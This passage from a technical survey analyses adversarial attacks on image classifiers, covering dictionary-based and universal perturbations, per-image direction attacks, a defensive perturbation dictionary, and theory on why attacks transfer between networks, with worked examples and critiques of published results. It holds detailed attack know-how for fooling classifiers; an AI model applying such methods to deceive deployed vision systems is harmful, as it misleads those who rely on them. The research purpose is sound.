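The other option is to let the attacker exceed the budget but penalize the excess, for example by λ times the sum of the squared amounts by which the values exceed their limits. The attacker can then take ordinary gradient steps in v, without projection. The solution usually goes slightly over the budget, because the penalty for a tiny excess is smaller than the gain from it. In the example, λ = 50 gives the coefficients (−0.20, −0.19). Rescaling once at the end shrinks them to (−0.18, −0.171), with a score of 0.009.

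ADiL's l2 penalty instead applies to the whole squared length and contains no ε. On its own, it gives coefficients in the ratio 2 to 1, which is best for an l2 budget but not for an l∞ one. The table compares the results for the l∞ budget of 0.18.

| Method | Final coefficients | Score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling after every step | (−0.18, −0.045) | 0.135 |
| Penalty on squared length, then one rescaling | (−0.18, −0.09) | 0.090 |
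| Penalty on the excess (λ = 50), then one rescaling | (−0.18, −0.171) | 0.009 |
| Exact projection after every step | (−0.18, −0.18) | 0 |

A larger λ brings the penalty method closer to the exact answer. At λ = 500, the remaining score is about 0.001. It also slows progress, because a penalty ten times as steep requires steps about a tenth as long to keep the coefficients from jumping back and forth across the limit. The excess depends on the size of the gradient, so the same λ allows larger violations on some images than on others. Without the final rescaling, fooling rates would again come from perturbations of unequal size. The abstract of *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* doesn't state how LIMANS handles the budget.

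### The cost of adding atoms together

Linear combinations of atoms have another disadvantage under an l∞ budget, even with an exact projection. FGSM moves every value by ε, so it uses the whole budget. A weighted sum of atoms usually has a few large values and many small ones, and the largest one limits how far the attacker can scale it up.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w that follow a bell curve, and the dictionary has a single atom pointing along w. The largest of the 150,528 weights is typically about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, so scaling the atom to fit a budget of 10/255 moves most pixel values by at most two or three brightness steps. This attack needs about 3.7 times the l∞ budget of FGSM for the same effect, even though its atom points in the best possible direction for an l2 attack.

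An atom equal to sign(w) would match FGSM, so an l∞ attacker should prefer atoms whose values all have the same magnitude. But sums of such atoms lose this property. If two unrelated atoms consist of +1s and −1s, adding them in equal amounts gives ±2 for about half the values and zero for the rest, which leaves about half the image unchanged. With many atoms in roughly equal amounts, the distribution of values approaches a bell curve again.

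One remedy is to clip after adding the atoms, even though the perturbation then leaves the span. As the coefficients grow, more values reach the limit, and the perturbation approaches ε · sign(Dv). With the single atom along w, this is exactly the FGSM perturbation, so the factor of 3.7 disappears. The attacker still has to find only M numbers. However, a value at its limit doesn't change when v changes slightly, so it adds nothing to the gradient. If the coefficients grow until every value is at its limit, the search stops.

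Liu and Canu learn their directions with a greedy algorithm and apply a non-linear projection to them. Their abstract doesn't specify the projection, but it may clip to an l∞ budget. If it does, the possible perturbations form a bent surface instead of a flat subspace, and the method's fooling rates would be higher than a purely linear dictionary could achieve at the same budget.

### How success should change with the number of atoms

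A hard budget makes the effect of dictionary size easier to interpret. With the best dictionary and coefficients, the fooling rate on the training images can't fall as atoms are added. It starts at or above the rate of the best universal perturbation and reaches the rate of the best specific attack by the time there are P independent atoms.

The number of atoms, M, that LIMANS needs to come close to an image-specific attack remains to be measured. The best evidence would be a curve of fooling rate against M at a fixed ε, with PGD and a strong universal perturbation tested on the same images.

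The fooling rate on new images could fall as atoms are added, because a larger dictionary can fit peculiarities of its training images. ADiL's fooling rate on LeNet dropped by 14 points between 10 and 15 atoms, possibly because the optimiser gave up some success to make the perturbations smaller. With a hard limit on perturbation size, shrinking them further doesn't improve the objective, so a similar drop would point to overfitting, a poor search or chance.

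## Other ways to share perturbations between images

A learned dictionary shares M atoms between all images, and an attack then finds M coefficients for each new image. The table shows four related methods that differ from this in what they share between images and what they find for each one.

| Method | Shared between images | Chosen for each image | Work for a new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | M atoms | M coefficients | Gradient steps on M numbers |
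| Universal direction | One atom | One coefficient | Gradient steps on one number |
| Set of L perturbations | L finished perturbations | Which one to add | At most L trials |
| Jacobian attack | Nothing | Directions and coefficients | A new Jacobian at every step |
| Attack dictionary for defence | Thousands of stored perturbations | Which blocks to use, and their coefficients | One large sparse optimisation |

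### One direction with a free coefficient

*Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) fixes a vector u of length 1 and gives image i the perturbation τᵢu, where τᵢ is any number between −ε and ε. This is a dictionary with one atom. In the four-pixel example, the atom (1, 1, 0, 0) flips both images, with coefficients of −0.225 and 0.225, although no universal perturbation can flip both.

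Choi and Farnia argue for directions by means of a game. The attacker picks a universal perturbation δ. A designer who knows δ then picks, from a set F of possible classifiers, the one with the lowest loss on the perturbed images:

max over δ of min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ L_f(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Suppose F contains every shifted copy f(x + b) of each of its classifiers f. The designer can then respond to δ by choosing f(x − δ), which gives the same output on the perturbed image as f gave on the clean one, so the attacker gains nothing from any δ.

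A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Choi and Farnia conclude that this game has no such equilibrium in which the attacker plays one fixed, non-zero δ. Their proof doesn't rule one out when an optimal classifier's average loss is the same under every δ within the budget, but in that case the attack couldn't raise the loss.

They call the assumption about shifted copies mild, but whether it holds depends on the architecture. A fully connected first layer can absorb any shift into its biases. A vision transformer can do the same with its position vectors if it learns a separate one for each image patch. A convolutional layer usually has only one bias per channel, which can't cancel a pattern that varies across the image.

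A direction is harder to undo because the designer doesn't know τᵢ. Subtracting a fixed vector helps with images pushed one way but hurts those pushed the other. The designer could remove the component along u from every image, since x − (u·x)u is the same whatever τᵢ is. But that also removes whatever the classifier learned from this direction, and Jetley and colleagues found that networks need their most vulnerable directions to classify images correctly.

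### Principal components and the equilibrium

To find u, Choi and Farnia replace the limit on τ with a penalty of (λ/2)τ². If the loss is linear near image i, with gradient gᵢ, their objective is the simplified case of ADiL's objective with a single atom. The best coefficient then raises the objective by (u·gᵢ)²/(2λ), and the best u is the first right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the gradients, so finding u is a form of principal component analysis.

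Applying the same approximation to a universal perturbation gives the average gradient. Opposite gradients cancel in an average but not in a sum of squares. In the four-pixel example, if the two images' losses are equally steep, their gradients are exactly opposite and average to zero, but the first singular vector still points along w.

If the gradient changes by at most ρ per unit of distance and λ is larger than ρ, the true gain lies between (u·gᵢ)²/(2(λ + ρ)) and (u·gᵢ)²/(2(λ − ρ)). At λ = 3ρ, the upper bound is twice the lower bound. The approximation is therefore most accurate when a heavy penalty keeps the perturbations short.

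SVD-Universal, the attack by Kamath and colleagues, also uses a top singular vector but first scales every perturbation to length 1. Choi and Farnia keep the gradients' lengths, so images with a steep loss count for more. Their algorithm works on random batches of B images and never stores the full matrix. It repeats the step

u ← u + (η/B) Σᵢ (u·gᵢ)gᵢ

with step size η, and shortens u to length 1 if it has grown longer. They also tried a more direct algorithm, which takes several gradient steps on each τᵢ and then one on u, using the actual loss.

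Their equilibrium theorem applies to the approximate game, in which the designer minimises the clean loss plus a multiple of the squared largest singular value of the gradient matrix. If every classifier that achieves this minimum has a unique largest singular value, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker uses one fixed direction. If up to r singular values tie for the largest, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker mixes directions within a fixed r-dimensional subspace.

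This rank-constrained version is a theoretical argument for a dictionary with several atoms, and it may be the more relevant case. Choi and Farnia found a unique largest singular value in their trained networks, but the theorem requires the largest value to be unique in classifiers built to make it small. Reducing the largest singular value tends to bring it level with the next, so ties are more likely in these classifiers. Choi and Farnia report no attacks with r above 1.

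The theorem also requires that a certain set of matrices be convex. The set contains one matrix for each classifier, which combines the classifier's loss with the products of its gradients. Convexity roughly means that for any two networks, there must be a third whose matrix is the average of theirs. There is no general reason for neural networks to have this property.

### How much the free coefficient adds

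The experiments include a useful control that uses the same direction but fixes its coefficient at the full budget for every image, which makes it an ordinary universal perturbation. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet at an l2 budget of 10% of the average image's norm.

| Network | Direction, fitted coefficient | Direction, fixed coefficient | Gradient-based universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
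| ResNet-18 | 96.7% | 93.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 56.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.0% | 87.2% | 67.9% |
| CaffeNet | 96.3% | 92.6% | 76.9% |
| VGG-19 | 94.6% | 92.2% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 95.2% | 92.7% | 78.8% |

Fitting the coefficient added only two to four points, and the other 12 to 36 came from a better direction. The coefficient's small contribution is surprising if the main weakness of a universal perturbation is that it pushes some images the wrong way. One possible explanation is the curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. The boundary bends around an image, so a long enough step either way crosses it, and the coefficient's sign may rarely matter at this large budget.

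The gradient-based universal perturbation is also a weak baseline. On CaffeNet, the original universal perturbation by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled more images at less than half the relative length, though differences in pixel scaling make that comparison rough. In Choi and Farnia's tests, GUAP, a universal attack that can do more than add a vector, had fooling rates of 86.5% to 96.2%, about the same as the direction with a fitted coefficient.

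On some networks, the methods' results differ more at smaller budgets. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% of the average norm, the principal-component direction fooled the network on 51% of test images, the direction from the more direct algorithm on 18%, and the universal perturbation on 13%. At 2%, all three were below 7%. The direct algorithm optimizes the real objective, so its poor result suggests that its search failed to find a good direction. It did better than the principal-component direction on EfficientNet with TinyImageNet, a set of smaller images in 200 classes, with a fooling rate of 84% against 77% at the 5% budget.

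### Transfer of directions

Choi and Farnia tested each network's direction on the other five networks and report that these directions transfer better than gradient-based universal perturbations. The table shows their published rates at the 10% budget, averaged over the six networks and over the 30 pairs of different networks.

| Dataset | Direction, own network | Direction, other networks | Universal, own network | Universal, other networks |
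|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 44% | 55% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91% | 68% | 75% | 60% |
| TinyImageNet | 98% | 84% | 95% | 84% |
| ImageNet | 95% | 63% | 72% | 42% |

The directions did better than universal perturbations on other networks in three of the four datasets, but they were also stronger on their own network. On ImageNet, they kept 67% of their success when moved to another network, while universal perturbations kept 59%. On CIFAR-10, both kept about 55%, and on the other two datasets universal perturbations kept slightly more. Most of the advantage in transfer seems to come from a stronger attack rather than from the property the game describes. The game also assumes a designer who knows δ and adapts to it, whereas these networks were trained without knowledge of the attack.

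The transfer score formula also uses the same τᵢ for the borrowed direction and the target's own direction, but it doesn't specify which network the attacker used to fit τᵢ. If it was the target, the attacker needed access to the target, and the test was easier than pure transfer.

The cosine between the directions for different networks is a second piece of evidence. On ImageNet, its absolute value was between 0.13 and 0.35, while universal perturbations had cosines of at most 0.01. Two random vectors of this dimension typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the directions overlap. But overlap is a poor predictor of transfer. On TinyImageNet, the universal perturbations were nearly orthogonal (cosines of at most 0.05) and transferred just as well as the directions.

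The signs of the cosines can't all be right. On CIFAR-10, the published values are −0.70 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, 0.54 for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, and 0.73 for ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. These correspond to angles of 134, 57 and 43 degrees. No three vectors can form these angles, because the largest exceeds the sum of the other two. The three values would be compatible if the first were 0.70. A direction's sign is arbitrary, so it may have changed between runs.

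### A set of perturbations to choose from

Another way to extend universal perturbations is to learn several and add whichever suits the image. Patracone, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint*, learn such a set jointly. With L perturbations, the idea amounts to

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ max over l of L(xᵢ + δ_l, yᵢ), subject to ‖δ_l‖ ≤ ε for every l

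In dictionary terms, the atoms are finished perturbations and v has a single 1, with zeros everywhere else.

Choosing one perturbation from a set avoids two difficulties of weighted sums. Every perturbation in the set already meets the budget, so the attacker never has to project or rescale. Each one can also use the full l∞ budget at every pixel, because the attacker never adds atoms together. An attacker who sees only the predicted class can try the L perturbations one after another, which takes at most L queries and no gradients.

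An attacker who must choose one perturbation from a set cannot combine them, whereas a dictionary of 30 atoms can produce a perturbation in any direction of a 30-dimensional subspace. A set would need more than 400 members to have one within 60 degrees of every such direction, and a perturbation 60 degrees off needs twice the l2 norm to cross a flat boundary. The set is competitive only if images fall into groups for which a few perturbations suffice.

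Joint learning encourages such groups because each image contributes a gradient only to the perturbation that works best on it, much as a clustering algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre. As can happen to a centre in clustering, a perturbation that is never the best for any image gets no gradient and stops improving.

Patracone and colleagues prove a bound on how well the perturbations fool a given model on unseen images. Patracone and colleagues describe its form as classical. For an attack score between 0 and 1, the textbook version holds with probability at least 1 − η:

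(expected score on new images) ≥ (average score on n training images) − 2R − √(ln(1/η)/(2n))

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the attacker could fit random signs. Each training image gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the attacker picks the allowed perturbation whose scores best match the signs. R is the average of this best match over random draws of the signs. Robustness researchers usually compute R over a set of models, but Patracone and colleagues compute it over perturbations, because here the model is fixed and the attacker chooses the perturbation.

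At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 11 percentage points with 128 training images, the number ADiL used, and 1.2 points with 10,000. R depends on the model and the budget. A set of L perturbations has at most L times the complexity of a single one, by a standard rule for the maximum of several functions, so a larger set may need more training images for the same guarantee. Patracone and colleagues also extend the bound to transfer.

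The algorithm is guaranteed to converge under Lipschitz continuity assumptions, a kind of assumption that was a problem for ADiL on ReLU networks. An earlier version, *Semi-Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), had two algorithms, one for small datasets and one for large ones. In its abstract, the attack is described as moving from universal towards specific as the number of perturbations grows. According to the 2024 abstract, the perturbations are also more interpretable, diverse and transferable, and the method improves on the best gradient-based universal perturbations. Neither abstract gives a fooling rate or a value of L, so it is unclear how many perturbations the method needs to approach a specific attack, or how it compares with a dictionary of the same size.

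### New directions for every image

A perturbation can be a weighted sum of a few directions without sharing any of them with other images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) describes RisingAttacK, an attack that builds perturbations this way. It solves a harder problem than changing the predicted class, because the classifier must rank K classes first, in an order the attacker chooses. For K = 3, the top three classes for a photograph of a dog might have to be car, tree and table, in that order.

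Each step has four parts:

1. Condense the classifier's 1,000 scores to 6K + 1 values and compute their Jacobian at the current image.
2. Write the desired ranking as linear inequalities Aδ ≤ c, with 6K rows in A.
3. Find the right singular vectors of A and search for the shortest suitable δ among their weighted sums.
4. Cap the largest 0.5% of the changes, keep all pixel values between 0 and 1, and start again from the new image.

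The singular vectors are enough because they span the rows of A. Any part of δ at right angles to all the rows adds length without affecting the inequalities, so the shortest solution has no such part. For K = 1, this reduces the number of unknowns from 150,528 to six.

One step in the published derivation is wrong, although it doesn't affect this argument. With the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ and coefficients z, the inequalities become UΣz ≤ c. Paniagua and colleagues replace them with Σz ≤ Uᵀc. This is valid for equations, but U generally has negative entries, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Coefficients that satisfy the new inequalities can therefore violate the original ranking conditions, and vice versa.

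They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with five random lists of targets for each image and each K. The table compares it with QuadAttacK, an earlier method that first solves the ranking problem in the network's internal features and then looks for an image that matches the solution. Both took 60 steps, and the norms are averages over successful attacks.

| Network | K | Success, QuadAttacK → RisingAttacK | l2 norm | Seconds per image |
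|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 99.96% → 99.92% | 1.44 → 0.61 | 5.3 → 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 20.8% → 66.4% | 11.8 → 7.0 | 3.4 → 17.0 |
| ViT-B | 1 | 99.98% → 93.9% | 1.57 → 0.44 | 2.6 → 1.3 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 99.8% → 57.1% | 3.6 → 1.2 | 4.4 → 4.4 |
| ViT-B | 10 | 91.3% → 99.4% | 4.5 → 2.0 | 4.6 → 8.3 |
| ViT-B | 30 | 32.7% → 95.3% | 9.7 → 9.7 | 5.2 → 43.4 |

For one target on ResNet-50, a perturbation of length 0.61 typically changes a pixel value by less than half a brightness step. Using only a small set of directions does not weaken the attack when the attacker can choose them for each image, but computing the Jacobian takes longer as K grows.

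Paniagua and colleagues say their attack, RisingAttacK, consistently beats QuadAttacK, but the claim relies on a combined measure that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of norms. On ViT-B with K = 5, RisingAttacK had a success rate 43 percentage points lower and still scored better on that measure, at 1.76 to 1. The low rate is odd because the same attack did far better with ten targets, a harder task. A problem with the search seems a more likely explanation than any special resistance at K = 5.

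The attack's success doesn't show that different images share directions, and neither does the Jacobian argument of Liu and colleagues. One could test this by stacking the singular vectors from many images and running the singular-value test on the stack. Paniagua and colleagues don't report such a test, but they suggest that defenders could reinforce a network along the directions with large singular values. That would be practical only if many images shared those directions.

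### A dictionary for taking attacks apart

A defender can use a dictionary of perturbations too. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, start from an attacked image x′ and try to recover the clean image, its class and the type of attack. They write

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a

The columns of D_s are training images, with one block per class. The columns of D_a are perturbations of training images, with one block for each combination of class and attack type (l1, l2 or l∞). Only the network is learned. The perturbations come from PGD, and Thaker and colleagues scale every column to length 1.

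They use 200 columns per block. For MNIST, with ten digits and three attack types, that makes 2,000 images and 6,000 perturbations, although an image has only 784 pixels. There are many ways to write x′ as a sum of so many columns, so the defender needs a rule for choosing among them. An attacked image should need only one block of images and one block of perturbations. The method therefore looks for the solution that

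minimises Σᵢ ‖c_s[i]‖₂ + Σᵢⱼ ‖c_a[i][j]‖₂

where i runs over classes and j over attack types. ADiL's l1 penalty sets single coefficients to zero, while this one sets whole blocks to zero. In practice, Thaker and colleagues allow a small error in the sum and solve a series of smaller problems that involve only the active blocks. They then pick the class and attack type whose blocks leave the smallest error.

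Thaker and colleagues expect one block of perturbations to suffice because a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of image space. All gradients in a region lie in a common subspace with at most one dimension per class. The gradient at a new image is then a weighted sum of the gradients at training images in the same region, if those gradients span the subspace. A single gradient spans only one direction, although they suggest that one training image may be enough.

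The argument also fits some attacks better than others. A one-step l2 attack follows the gradient, so it has this property. An l∞ attack generally doesn't, because it takes the gradient's sign. PGD may not either, because its steps can leave the region where they began.

The exact version of the method always finds the right class and attack type if, and only if, the correct pair of blocks can represent every possible attacked image with a smaller total norm than any combination of the wrong blocks. Thaker and colleagues give a geometric condition that guarantees this, based on two angles adapted to blocks:

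- The covering radius is the largest angle between any direction in the span of the correct blocks and the columns of those blocks. It is small if the columns are spread evenly through the span.
- The angular distance is the smallest angle between that span and the columns of all the other blocks.

Recovery is certain if the covering radius is smaller than the angular distance. A second theorem relaxes this by requiring the distance only from a special set of points in the span. In both cases the clean images and the perturbations must not share a direction, since otherwise the defender couldn't tell which of the two it came from. The overlap that Jetley and colleagues found could make this a problem for real networks.

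The conditions hold better for faces than for digits. Photographs of one face under different lighting lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. On the Yale-B set of 38 faces, the method classified 96% to 97% of attacked images correctly, compared with 4% to 54% for the attacked network. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that images of one digit don't form a subspace. The table gives their MNIST accuracies. The third column is for a network adversarially trained against all three norms (MSD). The last three attacks were not in the dictionary.

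| Test images | Undefended network | Adversarially trained | Blocks of images only | Blocks of images and perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.0% | 98.3% | 92% | 94% |
| l∞ PGD | 0.03% | 62.7% | 54% | 77.3% |
| l2 PGD | 44.1% | 70.2% | 76% | 85.3% |
| l1 PGD | 42.0% | 70.4% | 75% | 86.0% |
| l∞ MIM | 0.02% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 74.3% |
| l2 C&W | 0% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| l2 DDN | 0% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 87.2% |

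The last two columns isolate the effect of the perturbation dictionary. It added 9 to 23 points against the PGD attacks and 15 against MIM, a variant of PGD with momentum. Against C&W and DDN, which search for small perturbations, it lowered the result by about two points. Stored perturbations therefore help with new images mainly when the attack works like the one that produced them.

Identifying the type of attack was harder. The method correctly identified 73% of l∞ attacks, 46% of l2 attacks and 37% of l1 attacks, compared with 33% for guessing. The defender can remove much of a perturbation without knowing its type, since the blocks for different attacks on the same class probably overlap.

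Thaker and colleagues report an average gain of about 15 points over networks adversarially trained against all three norms. The gap is only nine points for a network trained only against l∞ attacks, which averaged 73.6% on the three PGD attacks. That network also did better than the block method on l∞ PGD, with 90.3%.

The comparison probably favours the block method as well. Its test images were perturbed to fool the undefended network, while the adversarially trained networks seem to have faced attacks aimed at themselves, since one of them scored 0.0% on l∞ PGD. An attacker who knew the dictionary could look for perturbations that its blocks represent badly, or that resemble images of another class. These tests don't measure how well the method would resist such an attacker, though Thaker and colleagues present it mainly as a way to analyse attacks rather than as a defence.

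## Whether one subspace works against many classifiers

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target classifier has to learn the dictionary on a source classifier. How well this works depends partly on what the attacker reuses on the target, because a dictionary attack can transfer in two senses.

### Reusing a perturbation or reusing the dictionary

In perturbation transfer, the attacker fits both the dictionary D and the coefficients v on the source, then adds the finished perturbation Dv to the image. Most of the literature uses "transfer" in this sense, including *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

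In dictionary transfer, the attacker keeps D but fits new coefficients on the target. This takes either the target's gradients or enough queries to estimate them. The black-box attack by Liu, Shi and colleagues reused directions in this way, though with an autoencoder instead of D.

With a perfect search, dictionary transfer succeeds whenever perturbation transfer does, because the attacker can reuse the source's coefficients on the target. Dictionary transfer can also succeed when perturbation transfer fails, as a second classifier for the four-pixel example shows. The image is again (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), the atoms are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the source has weights (2, 2, −4, 1). The target has weights (1, 1, 2, −4) and adds a constant of 0.8. Both classifiers give the image a score of 0.9.

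| Perturbation | Score on the source | Score on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fitted on the source: (−0.2, −0.2, 0, −0.1) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fitted on the target: (−0.05, −0.05, 0, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0 |

The source's perturbation has no effect on the target at any length, because the projections of the two classifiers' weights onto the plane of the atoms, (2, 2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, −4), are at right angles. With new coefficients, (−0.05, 0.2), the same two atoms give a perturbation of length 0.21 that brings the target to its boundary. This is about a tenth longer than the shortest unrestricted perturbation that reaches it.

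Dictionary transfer fails if the target's gradient has no component in the span of the atoms, for example when the target depends only on a pixel that no atom changes. But even a random subspace usually contains part of the gradient. With 100 random atoms, fooling a CIFAR-10 classifier with a flat decision boundary would take about 5.5 times the l2 norm needed without the subspace restriction.

Success with refitted coefficients therefore shows that two classifiers share directions only if the learned dictionary also beats a random one of the same size at the same budget. The ADiL abstract, like the LIMANS abstract, doesn't specify which kind of transfer it reports.

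### The case for a common subspace

The argument that one dictionary can work against many classifiers rests on three claims:

1. The perturbations that fool one classifier on different images lie near a small subspace.
2. The subspaces of different classifiers overlap.
3. The overlap comes from the data that the classifiers learned from.

Dictionary transfer needs only the first two. The third would let an attacker predict where a dictionary will transfer. If the data determine the subspace, a dictionary should work on any accurate classifier for the same data, whatever its architecture.

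The singular-value tests support the first claim for standard networks such as CaffeNet. The evidence is weaker for adversarially trained networks, because the class-wise study by Gupta and colleagues found that the singular values decay more slowly for them.

One can test the second claim by measuring the principal angles between two subspaces. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of two M-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of these angles. The average squared cosine, called the overlap, is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. For random subspaces it averages M/P, or about 3% for 100 atoms on CIFAR-10.

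*Information-Geometric Inverse Distillation for Enhancing Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses this measure to give a condition under which two models share their most sensitive directions, those along which the predicted probabilities change fastest. The overlap is large if the difference between the two models' sensitivities is small compared with the gap in sensitivity between directions inside the subspace and those outside it. Even then, a source direction strongly affects the target only if the target is sensitive throughout its own subspace. The condition applies at a particular image, and measurements are still needed to find out whether real classifiers meet it.

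### Counting the directions that two networks share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made an early measurement in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For each image, they looked for orthogonal perturbations that each fool one network when applied alone, then counted how many also fool a second network.

At most 1/α² orthogonal directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, because the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this many exist (rounded down, and up to the number of input values). On a flat boundary, α is the length of the smallest successful perturbation divided by the budget, so the count rises with the square of the budget, and a budget five times that length allows 25 orthogonal perturbations. The paper prints this ratio upside down and so wrongly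 says that the count falls as the budget grows.

The experiments used pairs of networks on MNIST with an l2 budget of 5, equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives averages per image. The last two columns show how often a random perturbation of length 5 from the span of the directions fooled each network.

| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Of these, also fool the target | Random perturbation, source | Random perturbation, target |
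|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The abstract reports a subspace of about 25 dimensions, but this counts directions for a single image. Each image has its own set, and the experiment didn't test whether different images share directions, so the figure isn't the size of a shared dictionary. A single atom is enough to attack a linear classifier on every image, yet at five times the smallest budget that classifier would also have 25 orthogonal directions, each with a component along the same gradient. The count therefore depends mainly on the size of the budget, and two networks can share many orthogonal perturbations just because their gradients at that image point in similar directions.

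The 99% rate for random perturbations is also hard to interpret. If the weights were randomly positive or negative, half of the perturbations would point away from a flat boundary, so the rate suggests that the weights were positive or that the boundary curves around the image. The convolutional networks, which are closer to modern classifiers, shared only about 15% of their directions, compared with 56% for the fully connected ones.

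Tramèr and colleagues left the l∞ version of the counting problem open. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) then gave a construction for it, in which each perturbation moves every pixel up or down by the full budget. With k perturbations, each has a cosine of 1/√k with the sign of the gradient. For k = 16, each moves 62.5% of the pixels in the harmful direction and the rest in the opposite direction.

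Tramèr and colleagues also compared boundaries directly, by moving from an image in a fixed direction and recording where each classifier changed its prediction. Along adversarial directions on MNIST, a network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation slightly longer than the minimum would therefore usually fool both. The boundaries of different kinds of classifier were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as towards the nearest image of another class. This supports the second claim, although the gap between boundaries was much larger for adversarial directions computed on a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin around its boundary.

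### Directions that accurate classifiers must share

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that simple classifiers must share some adversarial directions. They call v an adversarial direction for an image if adding some positive multiple of v, however large, makes the classifier misclassify the image.

Two linear classifiers can both be right on every training image and still have boundaries at very different angles, so the shortest way across one boundary may never cross the other. Charles and colleagues show that when a flat boundary can separate the training images, the classifier with the widest possible margin provides a direction that works against both. If w* is that classifier's weights and y is an image's label, +1 or −1, then −y·w* is an adversarial direction for that training image against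 every linear classifier that gets all the training images right.

The proof uses a standard fact about w*, which is that it equals Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ for some weights αᵢ that are never negative and satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other linear classifier with weights w and constant b, this gives

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)

The constant b contributes nothing to the sum, because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. A classifier that labels image i correctly has yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0, so the sum is positive. The weight vector of every accurate linear classifier is therefore less than 90 degrees from w*, and a long enough step along −y·w* must cross that classifier's decision boundary.

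This is a dictionary with one atom that depends only on the data, as the third claim requires. However, the perturbation length that the theorem guarantees to be sufficient is inversely proportional to the classifier's margin. The margin can be arbitrarily small, so this length can be arbitrarily large. Charles and colleagues remark that one constant length works for every such classifier and every training image, but their corollary proves only that, for each classifier, it works on at least one image.

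A second theorem allows for errors and separate training sets. Two linear classifiers without constants learn independently from samples of n images from the same distribution. No image is longer than R and no weight vector longer than B, and each classifier is right by a score of at least 1 on all but a share ρ of its sample. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction, reversed for the other class, then works against both classifiers on at least

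(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

images from each sample. For n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, that is 58% of the images. For BR = 50, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

The result for neural networks covers two-layer ReLU networks with a single output, non-negative weights in the last layer and a positive threshold. For any dataset with both labels, one direction works against every such network that classifies the dataset correctly, at every input that the network rightly labels −1. These conditions make the region labelled −1 convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The shared direction runs from a training image a with label −1 to a training image b with label +1. If a ray in this direction from some point in the region stayed inside, the parallel ray from a would also stay inside, because the region is convex. But the ray from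 a reaches b, which is outside the region.

The theorem has little bearing on small perturbations. One full step from a along the shared direction turns the image into b, a real example of the other class, so the step would not count as an adversarial perturbation. Charles and colleagues describe limiting the norm as a natural extension. Trained networks also usually have negative weights in the last layer, so the −1 region need not be convex.

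They also prove that the ReLU direction works against linear classifiers, whose two regions are both convex, but that w* need not work against ReLU networks. To test transfer, they trained 50 networks and 50 SVMs on random sets of 10,000 MNIST images and attacked them with iterated FGSM. Perturbations from the networks fooled the SVMs much more often than random noise did, while perturbations from the SVMs fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise. An attacker might therefore do better to learn a dictionary on the more complex of two classifiers, although the experiment tested only whether perturbations transfer, not whether dictionaries do.

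### Whether the overlap comes from the data

A perturbation computed without any classifier directly tests the third claim. Tramèr and colleagues took MNIST images of 3s and 7s and moved each one a distance of 4 in the direction from its own class's average image to the other's. This perturbation is again a single atom, with a coefficient of plus or minus 4 depending on the digit.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the shift |
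|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Every classifier lost accuracy, so the data alone determine at least one direction that all four share. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them correctly. The convolutional network was the least affected, and the only one that didn't meet the conditions of the accompanying theorem, under which shifting the image must shift the network's internal features in roughly the direction from one class average to the other.

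The same paper shows that classifiers trained on the same data need not share adversarial directions. Perturbations normally transfer well between linear and quadratic classifiers of 3s and 7s, with over 60% transferring at a length of 4. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels near the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The sign of the two pixels' product now identifies the digit, but only the quadratic classifier can compute products.

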